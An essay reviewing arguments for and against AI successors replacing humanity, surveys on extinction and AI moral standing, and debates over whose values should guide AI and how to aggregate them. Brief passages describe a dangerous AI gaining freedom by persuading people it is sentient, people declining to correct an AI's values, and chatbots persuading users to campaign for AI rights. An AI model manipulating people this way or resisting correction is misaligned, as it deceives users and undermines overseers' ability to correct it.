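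In a 2018 post that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later analysed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when an AI that doesn't share our goals might still be morally valuable. If some such AIs would be good successors, failing to align AI would not always be a catastrophe, and it would be useful to know which ones to build. One candidate he discussed was a civilisation that had evolved inside a simulation. Its members would not have been trying to do what we want, but they might have come to care about one another for much the same reasons we did.

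Christiano was not enthusiastic about AI successors in general. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes him as saying that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants, "whatever they choose to do". He thought this feeling came from comparing AIs to children, when it would be just as accurate to compare them to the companies we create. Few people would be proud of creating an automated soft drinks company that spread through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

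*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* itself is more optimistic. It argues that people who expect unaligned AI to be worthless often have in mind a stereotype, the "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Its evidence includes an informal Twitter poll, which is weak support. If critics do rely on a stereotype, real systems may turn out better than they fear, but we would still need a positive reason to think those systems' lives would have value.

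A compromise might avoid the choice. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what to do if AIs that pursued the good ended up with aims alien to human values. It suggests, among other options, a deal in which present human values govern our region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. This would undercut Shiller's third premise, because humans and their successors would no longer have to compete for the same land and energy. But humans would depend on the successors to keep the deal long after the successors had become more powerful.

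### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. Shiller makes a more careful version of the charge. He says that attachment to our own kind leads to familiar biases about sex, race and species, and that a fair reader should try to set them aside.

Bernard Williams answered this kind of argument in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He noted that racists rarely give "he's white" as their whole reason. They add claims about intelligence or character, which turn out to be false. But "she's a human being" can be a reason to help someone on its own. Williams also denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans could prove unimportant. In his view, whatever matters has to matter to someone, and human lives matter to us.

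Williams imagined benevolent aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies. They come to Earth and propose, for good reasons, to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. An opponent of speciesism might think we ought to join them on principle. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

That question could make anyone uneasy, since nationalists ask it too. Loyalty to one's own has limits. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but she may not burn down the stranger's house to keep her child warm. Likewise, if artificial minds already existed and could suffer, our loyalty to humans would not entitle us to do whatever we liked to them. Whether they should have a say in collective decisions is a separate matter. But until we create such minds, we are not ignoring anyone's interests by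 staying as we are. This is true even if some future beings could deserve moral priority over humans, a possibility that *Superhuman Moral Standing* considers.

Williams's argument also doesn't depend on humans being better than their successors. Someone can agree that a world of successors would be just as good, or a little better, and still decline to make way. Panickssery takes this position. She would prefer a future in which our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if more slowly and with less total well-being. She doesn't object to change as such, since humans evolved from earlier apes. She compares succession to a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The chimpanzees' line would end there, however admirable the llamas were.

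A successionist could reply that descent doesn't have to be biological, since adopted children are also their parents' children. But an adopted child joins a family that goes on existing. The comparison would work well if some parents chose artificial children because they wanted them, while others kept having human ones. It is harder to apply to a plan that eventually leaves no human families.

Shiller's view faces a practical difficulty. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. Shiller rejects force. But if everyone remains free to have children, a single religious community that keeps having them would be enough to keep humanity alive. The extinction Shiller has in mind would require practically everyone to agree, over many generations.

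### Who believes this, and why it spreads

Torres calls these views "pro-extinctionism" and accuses their supporters of using misleading language. Many of them say they want to avoid human extinction, but some define "humanity" to include any descendants we might have, including artificial ones. Torres therefore distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. A person who fears only final extinction could say that humanity had survived even if our species had died out, as long as it left successors.

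The distinction is useful when a technologist promises to protect humanity's future, because it lets people ask which kind of extinction he means. The label is less fair to some of the people Torres applies it to. Torres includes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, because he signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading to a computer. Torres argues that the upload wouldn't be Altman, because a self can't exist in two copies as an upload could. If that is right, it shows that Altman is mistaken about how to survive, not that he wants everyone else to disappear.

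Torres also concludes that pro-extinctionism is closer to the mainstream than to the fringe, because powerful people in Silicon Valley accept it. Vox agrees that it is becoming influential, and found staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the New York symposium. Those who attended did not necessarily agree with it, however. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool.

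Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of experts on Lex Fridman's podcast. In these public disputes about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about almost everything about the danger, yet both treat human extinction as unacceptable. A successionist would disagree with both about values. One podcast can't show how common successionists are, and some may not share their opinion in public. To attend the symposium, Vox's reporter had to agree not to name anyone except the keynote speakers.

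Kulveit focuses on why the view might spread, rather than on how many people hold it. He says that ideas compete for believers, and that an idea can spread because it relieves a mental conflict, whether or not it is true. People who build AI have several such conflicts. They want to think of themselves as good, but they work to speed up AI while knowing the arguments that it could be disastrous. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad, and extinction is dreadful to think about. Most people also like to be on the winning side, and have learned to associate new technology with progress. Successionism relieves all of these conflicts at once, because it lets builders see themselves as heroes and regard humanity's replacement as an achievement.

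Kulveit's account doesn't show that successionism is false, and he doesn't claim it does. A commenter on his post objected that it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. That seems right, since they too can see themselves as heroes in a drama about the fate of the world. Kulveit's account is a reason to give little weight to succession's appeal to many AI developers, but we still need to examine Shiller's premises.

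One of the arguments Kulveit offers in an appendix applies widely. He says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the likely forms would be good. Someone could welcome successors chosen after long thought by a far wiser civilisation, yet do everything possible to prevent companies racing one another from producing them by accident. He adds that an AI's ability to persuade us is no sign of moral progress, since some chatbots that are not especially wise have already convinced users to campaign for AI rights.

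### What ordinary people think about extinction

Two sets of experiments have tested public judgements about human extinction, but neither offered participants a future in which artificial successors remain, so they don't directly test views on replacement. The Blue Rose poll comes a little closer. It found that most Americans disliked the idea of a future run by AI, but such a future could still include many people.

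Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave 2,507 people a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked the participants who gave this ranking whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and everyone dead.

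Suppose one person scores the three outcomes 100, 30 and 0. The first difference is 70 and the second is 30, so for her most of the harm is done once 80% of people have died. Another person might score them 100, 60 and 0, which makes the differences 40 and 60. For him the second difference is greater, although it involves far fewer deaths, because humanity can recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. Schubert and colleagues say that people like him find extinction "uniquely bad".

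They also varied the description. Some participants read about zebras, and others about a catastrophe that made people sterile without killing them. Some were reminded that survivors could go on to have a long future. A final group read that if humanity survived, it would eventually live in a world without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only participants who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

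| Description | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Oxford students gave similar answers. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 37% for the plain description to 77% for the utopia. Among 71 people who considered reducing such risks the most important cause, large majorities found extinction uniquely bad under both descriptions. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths unless something draws their attention to the future, and that they care how good that future would be.

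The sterility version is closest to the extinction Shiller has in mind, because nobody dies early. About twice as many British participants found the loss of the whole species uniquely bad in this version as in the one with deaths. The increase among Americans was smaller and could have been due to chance. But the sterility in these scenarios was a disaster that befell people, whereas Shiller proposes extinction by choice.

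We can't tell from the wording whether the utopia result supports the successionists. It might, if participants thought extinction was terrible because it forfeits a wonderful future, since successors could still reach that future. But participants in the utopia version also read that after extinction no humans would ever live again and that all human knowledge and culture would be lost. Some may have been thinking about the missing happiness, which successors could supply, and others about the missing humans, whom successors couldn't replace. The sentence about lost culture appeared in no other version, so it may also account for part of the jump from 50% to 77%. To separate these reasons, researchers would need to add an outcome in which humans die out and conscious machines inherit both the culture and the utopia.

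An earlier study in the same paper is relevant to the idea that successors would be good because there could be so many happy ones. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), close to the midpoint. People who leaned towards yes were somewhat more likely to think human extinction would be bad. In the same group, 78% called extinction bad when they had to choose between "bad" and "not bad".

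The other set of experiments, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, asked how much priority people give to preventing extinction, in five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants thought preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets, but they saw it as one important problem among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. Participants said the chance would have to be about 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Giving them reasons to rank it higher made little difference.

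## Whose values should count?

If humanity ever had to decide whether to let artificial minds take its place, it would matter whether a company's engineers, the citizens of one country or everyone alive made the decision. It also matters who makes smaller decisions, such as what a chatbot tells a teenager about God.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) examines the idea that AI should act on the combined ethical views of society. He argues that society has no single combined view for an AI to discover, because the result depends on three decisions: who has standing (whose values or interests count), how to measure what each of them values, and how to combine the measurements. Standing and measurement come first, because rules for combining values need something to combine.

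Baum argues that designers can't avoid these decisions by leaving them to the AI, because whatever it works out will depend on how they set it up. A process can extend standing to new groups only if those who already have it agree. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

He considers three reasons to consult society at all. The first is that designers may not want to think about ethics themselves, but this reason fails because they still have to make the three decisions. The second is that a crowd may be wiser than one person, but checking that requires a standard of wisdom that didn't come from the crowd. The third is harder to dismiss: people deserve a say in what affects them.

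However, someone's interests can count even if they have no say. A two-year-old can't vote, but any decent society takes her interests into account. Some of those who might count have a good claim to a say, and others only to protection.

### Developers, users and citizens

The case for using developers' values is that developers know their system best, that a small team is more likely than all of humanity to agree on something coherent, and that the public can hold a named company responsible. But in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) calls AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Baum adds that people who work in AI are disproportionately men from certain backgrounds. Still, developers can't simply remove their influence, since even consulting everyone would be their decision.

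Users live with what the system does, and they usually know their own aims better than a company does. But they aren't the only people affected. Baum imagines a driverless car that learns to drive from its passengers. They want to arrive quickly, so it drives fast, and other people breathe the fumes. One study he cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13% with the car's programming. Users can also teach a system to behave badly, as they did in 2016 with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned obscenities from people on Twitter. And a company that learns from its users will hear most from its heaviest users, who may have little in common with the people around them.

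The citizens of a state already have elections and courts that can settle what AI may do. Gabriel sees the appeal of letting each state decide, because people would live under principles of justice that their own society endorses. But he gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some societies endorse oppressive practices, and controlling a territory doesn't give anyone the right to use AI for such practices. Even decent societies come into conflict because they disagree about what is right. And advanced AI may be as hard to divide by country as the internet, whose basic design affects people everywhere despite governments' efforts to control it locally.

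### Everyone alive, the unborn and the dead

Counting everyone alive avoids having to justify excluding anyone. It also means counting murderers, and Baum quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences". Some democracies take the vote away from convicted criminals. But someone would have to define who is too antisocial to count, and ideas about madness and deviance have changed greatly over the centuries. Leaving out children would tilt the result towards the views of older people, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Reaching all eight billion people would also be difficult in practice. Many have never used a chatbot, and some, such as infants and people with advanced dementia, can't answer questions about one.

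One argument for counting future people's values is that they could vastly outnumber us, since the earth may stay habitable for a few billion years. They also can't object if we use up resources or lock in rules they would hate. Baum notes that people typically care less about future events than about present ones, so an AI that learned only from living people would probably neglect later generations.

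The economist Stephen Marglin, by contrast, thought it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. If AI will shape what later generations value, whoever controls it could also create voters who approve of it. That possibility is a better argument against giving future people a say than against protecting them, because we can be fairly sure they will want clean water whatever their religious beliefs.

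Nobody can consult the unborn, so someone has to speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who advises public bodies but can't overrule them. Baum points out that choosing a proxy raises the original problems again, because somebody must decide who speaks for the unborn and how to find out what the proxy thinks. If the unborn had votes in proportion to their numbers, their proxy would outvote everyone alive.

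The dead are the least popular candidates for having their values counted. Still, people keep promises to them and carry out their wills, and the builders of a cathedral may still have some claim on its future. But Thomas Paine called governing from beyond the grave the most ridiculous of tyrannies. The dead won't have to live with the results, and they can't change their minds, as many defenders of slavery might have if they had lived longer. Their surviving writings also come mostly from people with education and power. Yet the dead already influence AI, because developers train language models on old books as well as new ones.

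### Animals and digital minds

Baum's best argument for counting animals' values comes from farming. Robots already manage livestock in some places. If they learn values only from humans, and mainly from farm managers, they may treat animals more callously than farmhands do. Moret accordingly argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that a superintelligence should take account of the volitions of sentient beings in general.

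The opposing view is that animals need human protectors rather than votes, because a cow has no opinion about how society should work. Giving cows a say might end livestock farming, which many people depend on. A designer who wanted to consult a cow could observe her behaviour or scan her brain. Baum warns that any interpretation would rest on sweeping assumptions, because no human knows what it is like to be a cow. However, concluding that she dislikes pain requires few assumptions.

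Digital minds are the hardest case. Baum cites the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard, who argues that if an AI has complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits, denying it standing goes against the basic principles of democratic societies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the problem by never building such machines.

Software is easy to copy. Suppose a country of ten million people gives each conscious AI a vote, and a company starts a hundred million copies of one system. The copies would win every election. Baum compares disenfranchising them for this reason to apartheid, under which a white minority kept the vote from the Black majority. But the Black majority were not copies of one person, and no one had designed their political opinions. If a company can choose what its systems want, letting them vote may give the company control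 of their votes.

GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* warns that someone could deliberately shift a society's average values by changing its population, through fertility policy or even genocide.

It is also hard to tell whether a system feels anything. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, describes two possible mistakes. If people wrongly deny that AI systems are sentient, billions of these systems could suffer in conditions akin to slavery. If people wrongly believe that AI systems are sentient, they may spend resources on the welfare of systems that feel nothing, or refuse to correct an AI's values because doing so seems like brainwashing. A dangerous system might even gain more freedom by persuading people that it was sentient. Protecting AI systems from cruelty would guard against the first mistake and require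 only modest sacrifices, but giving them votes would make the second mistake much more dangerous.

### Finding out what they value

Even a single person's values can be hard to measure. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI that recorded her driving would infer that she wants speed, while one that gave her a questionnaire would infer that she wants to save energy. A designer could defend either result as her true view. A designer who picks the method that gives the better answer is making an ethical choice for her.

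Baum cites a review of 41 sets of measurements of how much people discount the future, with annual rates ranging from −6% to infinity. A benefit worth 100 that arrives in fifty years is worth about 5 today at a rate of 6%, and nothing at an infinite rate. At −6% it is worth about 2,200, because a negative rate makes later benefits count for more. Some of the variation comes from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from how the rates were measured. An AI could therefore plan for the distant future or ignore it, depending on which experiment's rate its designers chose.

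One response is to measure what people would want after careful thought. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the conclusion that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. But to call this a change for the worse, Baum needs a standard for better values, and he has just argued that designers can't get one from society without making ethical choices. A defender of reflection could also say that Benatar made a mistake that more reflection would correct, though neither side can easily test its claim.

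### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's plan for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, is the most ambitious attempt to measure what people would want after reflection. He begins with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and wants the diamond that is in one of them. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would ask for if he knew better his "volition".

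The AI would start with a model of every living person's mind, as detailed as necessary. It would then work out how each person's wishes would change under several conditions.

If people *knew more*, they would drop wishes based on factual mistakes, as Fred would drop his wish for box A. If they *thought faster*, they would notice better ways to get what they want and consequences they had missed.

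If people *were more the people they wished they were*, they would lose the wishes they are ashamed of. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. The AI detects that Fred is really acting out of hatred, and that he sincerely believes hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.

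Finally, the AI would work out what people would want if they *had grown up farther together*, rather than what each would conclude alone. Yudkowsky prefers this because people learn kindness partly from one another. Baum is less sure, since groups also produce groupthink and favouritism, and people working largely alone produced some of the best moral philosophy.

Yudkowsky names three ways these steps can go wrong. *Spread* means the AI can't predict what a person would want. *Muddle* means her wishes contradict one another. *Distance* means she would find her extrapolated wishes hard to recognise. She would readily agree with a short-distance result if someone explained it to her, but a long-distance result would baffle her.

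The AI then compares everyone's results and looks for agreement. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example of likely agreement, which is that nearly all humans would not want an AI to turn them into paperclips.

Where the results diverge, the AI should mostly hold back. If humanity has not yet made a decision that its future depends on, the AI should leave the options open. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill our lives with cheesecake now. If people's wishes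 turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

Yudkowsky intended CEV as an "initial dynamic", a process for asking humanity what should come next, rather than as a permanent government. The answer might be a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that some of his rules about agreement might not belong in the initial process, because they could make that process too hard to replace. He left his original version in the essay to show that he was still working on the idea.

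CEV also assumes that engineers can get a superintelligence to pursue a very complicated goal. In a later version, Yudkowsky recommends CEV only to someone extremely confident that they can do this. His original essay does not explain how to build it.

### Why start with all living humans?

Yudkowsky's main reason for including everyone is fairness between the people who might build such an AI. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to worry about ruining the future. He would advise them not to trust their present beliefs and to include everyone, not only Muslims. They would think that he, an atheist, was deeply mistaken, and would give him the same advice. So he concludes that he should follow it himself. If every team expected the others to include everyone, they would also have less reason to fight over who finishes first.

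He also wants to be able to correct mistakes. Each person could instead get an AI that serves her own volition, but he thinks humanity would then be stuck with whatever rules the programmers had written for dealings between people. A collective process can choose to become an individual one, but not the reverse. He applies the same reasoning to whose volition is included. If people would want chimpanzees to be citizens once they had thought about it, a process that began with humans could admit them.

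The objection is that starting the process with humans already settles the moral question it claims to leave open. Chimpanzees are included only if humans would want them included. Perhaps humans would care about animals after reflection, but that doesn't explain why the animals' fate should depend on it. Animals can't give Yudkowsky advice, as the cautious terrorists could. The process resembles men voting on whether women should vote, except that animals can't campaign to be included.

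Some defenders say humans belong in the starting group because they are the ones who can build AI or fight over it. This argument from power may explain why a deal between humans would hold, but it would equally justify leaving out poor people in countries with no AI industry, whom Yudkowsky includes. If they count because they are people, and not because they are dangerous, he needs a moral reason for including them, and he must then also consider moral reasons for including others.

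Including animals from the start would also cause problems. Nobody knows what it would mean for a frog to know more or think faster, and a frog that understood politics might have little in common with the original frog. Yudkowsky sees a similar problem with a six-month-old infant, whose extrapolated wishes might not include growing into a human adult. Protecting animals and infants by a fixed rule would avoid extrapolating their minds, but somebody would have to decide what the rule should be.

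He is reluctant to write any such rule, even for adults. He admits that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. A bill of rights would prevent this, but he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He would accept a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the AI off. The judge would have to be broad-minded, since someone from 1800 might well have vetoed the year 2000. But choosing a judge would give one person's values a power that no one else's had.

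### Principles people can accept for different reasons

Gabriel expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing about morality. He looks for principles for AI that they could accept anyway, rather than trying to predict what they would want if they were wiser. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons.

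Human rights are his most promising example. People can support them for different reasons, such as believing that life is sacred or wanting to reduce suffering, and scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But rights against harm, which have the widest support, give an AI less guidance about which goals to pursue than more contested rights to goods such as health care. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone would have to work out what they require of a machine.

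A review of 84 published AI ethics codes found that they were converging on transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. Gabriel is cautious about this apparent consensus because the codes interpret these words differently. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. He thinks they would want AI to be safe, and probably open to human control. They might also want it to benefit the world's worst-off people first, in case they turned out to be among them. The veil removes bias between those behind it but doesn't determine who is included, and people who might turn out to be chickens would choose very different rules for farm robots.

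Gabriel returned to the subject with Geoff Keeling in *A matter of principle?* (2025), which presents alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that developers have to justify an AI's behavior to everyone it affects, so it isn't enough for the AI to follow its user's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving. Writing it may follow the landlord's intentions exactly, but the tenant has a claim too. They want fair processes to produce the principles that settle such cases. This approach gives the tenant standing even if she isn't a customer, but it helps less with beings who can't take part in a process or understand a justification.

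### Whose values guide today's models

Smart and colleagues reviewed alignment papers and found that researchers often leave open whose values should count. An AI system still gets its values from sources such as the training text, the people who rate its answers, and the company's rules.

Two studies from 2023 tried to identify whose opinions the language models of the time expressed. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues) compared several models' answers to American opinion poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and the groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. That gap remained even when the researchers told a model to answer as a member of a particular group. People over 65 and widowed people were among the worst represented. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and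 colleagues) made a similar comparison between countries. The further a country was culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70).

Companies have since replaced those models, and later work casts some doubt on the method. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that changing only the format of a question could change which culture a model seemed to match, and that matching a culture on some issues didn't predict matching it on others. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave models many choices between pairs of outcomes, and inferred from these choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States. Probably no one at OpenAI intended this. But forcing a model to choose may create a ranking that would not affect its ordinary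 answers.

Developers now publish documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, separates those whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should consider. The first group is Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. The second is much wider and includes nonhuman beings whose welfare matters. Where ethical traditions disagree, Anthropic favours conduct that a wide range of people could reasonably accept, an approach close to Gabriel's. It also says it is uncertain whether Claude itself has moral status.

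OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then users' requests. By default, models should describe the main views on a contested question fairly, but OpenAI does not ask them to be neutral about clear violations of human rights. In 2025 the company asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. Most of their answers agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes they suggested.

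Both companies therefore offer protection to many more people than they offer a say. Claude should consider the interests of a farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot, but that farmer has no way to change the constitution. Even the people OpenAI consulted could only make suggestions, and the company chose which to accept.

### Public views on the standing of AI

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys of American adults are the best-known surveys on whether AI itself should count. In 2023, one in five respondents believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. In a supplementary survey that year, 43% supported welfare standards to protect AI systems, and 68% agreed that we must not cause language models unnecessary suffering if they develop the capacity to suffer. About seven in ten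 supported a ban on developing sentient AI.

These answers are consistent. Someone may want nobody to build a conscious machine because they think it would be wrong to mistreat one. But the percentages may be too high, because people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. In the same survey, 71% supported regulation to slow AI development, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead, which adds up to more than 100%.

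*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median member of the public put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 5%, and the median researcher at 1%. For the chance that one would have it by 2100, the medians were 60% and 70%. On average, both groups wanted to be about 60% confident that an AI had experiences before giving it some moral consideration.

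Respondents also considered how to treat an AI they were confident had subjective experience. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, and "computing rights" such as access to energy. They were divided about protecting its welfare for its own sake, and support for protecting it was closer to the level for businesses than for animals. Yet strong majorities wanted to hold it accountable for its actions.

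In 2026 polls, large majorities of Americans rejected legal rights for AI. These responses seem less sympathetic than those to the 2023 AIMS question, but opinion may not have hardened, because the AIMS question stipulated that the AI was sentient and most people may doubt that AI will be.

That could change as AI takes on more human roles. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, a majority of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most of the researchers thought it could do all of these without it. When AI systems do such work well, people may conclude that they are conscious, while the experts who built them see no evidence of it.

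## How can values be combined when some people will not trade theirs?

A country that has decided whose values count and measured them still needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's values into one decision. The usual rules suit people who will accept less of one thing to get more of another. When someone refuses such a trade, some of these rules override her and others let her block every option.

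In a hypothetical case, three equally large groups have to agree on how much AI should decide. Humans make the decisions everywhere under option X, AI makes them everywhere under option Y, and each region chooses under option Z. Each group scores the options, and a score of 0 means that an option is worth no more to the group than failing to agree.

| | X: humans decide | Y: AI decides | Z: each region chooses |
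|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Group 3 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Sum | 14 | 19 | 18 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 168 |

Group 1 wants humans to make all major decisions, as did most Americans polled by Blue Rose. Group 2 also resembles some real people. In a poll that Tasioulas mentions in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. Group 3 trusts AI and would accept human rule, but dislikes having different arrangements in every region.

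### Adding, voting and bargaining

Utilitarians add the scores and choose the option with the highest total, so that everyone's gains and losses count equally. Y wins by 19 to 18, although Group 1 gets nothing from it. If Group 1 gives Y a 0 because it thinks that rule by machines violates human dignity, adding the scores lets Group 3's convenience make up for that 0, which is a trade Group 1 refuses to make.

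Another rule, associated with Rawls, is to choose the option whose worst-off group does best. It selects Z, where the lowest score is 3. But this rule ignores how well the other groups do, so it would choose an option that gave the three groups 3 each over one that gave them 2, 100 and 100.

Majority voting needs only rankings, so nobody has to decide whether one group's 7 means the same as another's. Y wins again, because Groups 2 and 3 both put it first. Z also loses to X, because Group 3 ranks Z last, so majority rule puts Z at the bottom even though it is the only option that offers every group something. The votes show that Group 1 likes Y least, but not whether it finds Y slightly worse or intolerable.

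Voting can also fail to produce any winner. If Group 2 comes to like Z slightly more than Y, one majority prefers X to Z, another prefers Z to Y, and a third prefers Y to X. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result, because the option that enters last always wins.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. He required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of any two options depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's. One way out is to consider how strongly people feel, but then somebody has to compare the strength of different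 people's feelings. Arrow also assumed that everyone can rank all the options, but someone who declines to compare two sacred things hasn't ranked one against the other.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargaining. It measures how much each party gains compared with having no agreement, multiplies these gains, and selects the option with the largest product. Z wins with 7 × 8 × 3 = 168, and the other options score 0 because each leaves one group with no gain. Multiplying favours parties that have gained little. Raising Group 3's score for Z from 3 to 4 would add 56 to the product, while raising Group 2's from 8 to 9 would add only 21.

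### When a group cares more, or says it does

Suppose Group 1 triples all its scores. The sums become 34, 19 and 32, so X wins. Group 1 may care three times as much as before, or it may be exaggerating. If people express sacred values as very large numbers, adding the scores lets whoever names the largest number decide. If two groups claim infinite losses on opposite sides, the sum is undefined.

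The product rule still selects Z, now with a product of 504. Tripling one group's scores triples every product, so the order of the options cannot change. Nash's rule therefore works without comparing the strength of different people's feelings. The drawback is that the choice stays the same even if Group 1 really would suffer three times as much.

The worst-off rule also still selects Z here, but exaggeration can backfire under it. A group that reports high scores looks well off, so groups do better by reporting low ones.

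Finally, suppose Group 1 goes back to its original scale but gives 0 to everything except X. Every product is now 0, because Group 2 gets nothing from X and Group 1 gets nothing from Y or Z. Under Nash's rule, all the options therefore tie with each other and with having no agreement. The lowest score is also 0 for every option. Adding the scores still gives a winner, Y, which Group 1 scores at 0. Refusing to trade therefore gives Group 1 a veto under Nash's rule but doesn't protect it when scores are added.

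A veto also gives groups a reason to exaggerate their objections. Suppose a further option, W, lets humans decide everywhere except in one small trial region, and the three groups score it 9, 1 and 4. Its product is 36, far below Z's 168. But if Group 1 falsely scores Z at 1, Z's product drops to 24 and W wins. Group 1 then gets an option it values at 9 instead of 7. Multiplying scores stops a group from gaining by inflating all its numbers, but not by pretending to refuse an option.

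Even a sincere refusal may not justify a 0. If the groups would go to war without an agreement, a 0 for Z means that letting regions choose would be as bad as war. Baron and Leshner found that many refusals are less absolute than that. A mediator could ask Group 1 what it expects to happen if the talks fail. She could also ask the other groups for a symbolic concession, since such concessions have weakened some refusals that offers of money had strengthened.

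It also helps to find out why a group refuses an option. In *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, Victor and Bélisle-Pipon reviewed 115 papers on medical AI and found 44 conflicts between values. The most common was between accuracy and transparency, because a system that doctors can understand may be less accurate. Some researchers reply that if hospitals want transparency for the sake of accountability, they can get accountability through their procedures instead. Similarly, if Group 1 rejects Z because nobody could appeal against an AI's decision, a guaranteed appeal to a human might raise the group's score for Z, but it would not be enough if the group objects to rule by machines as such.

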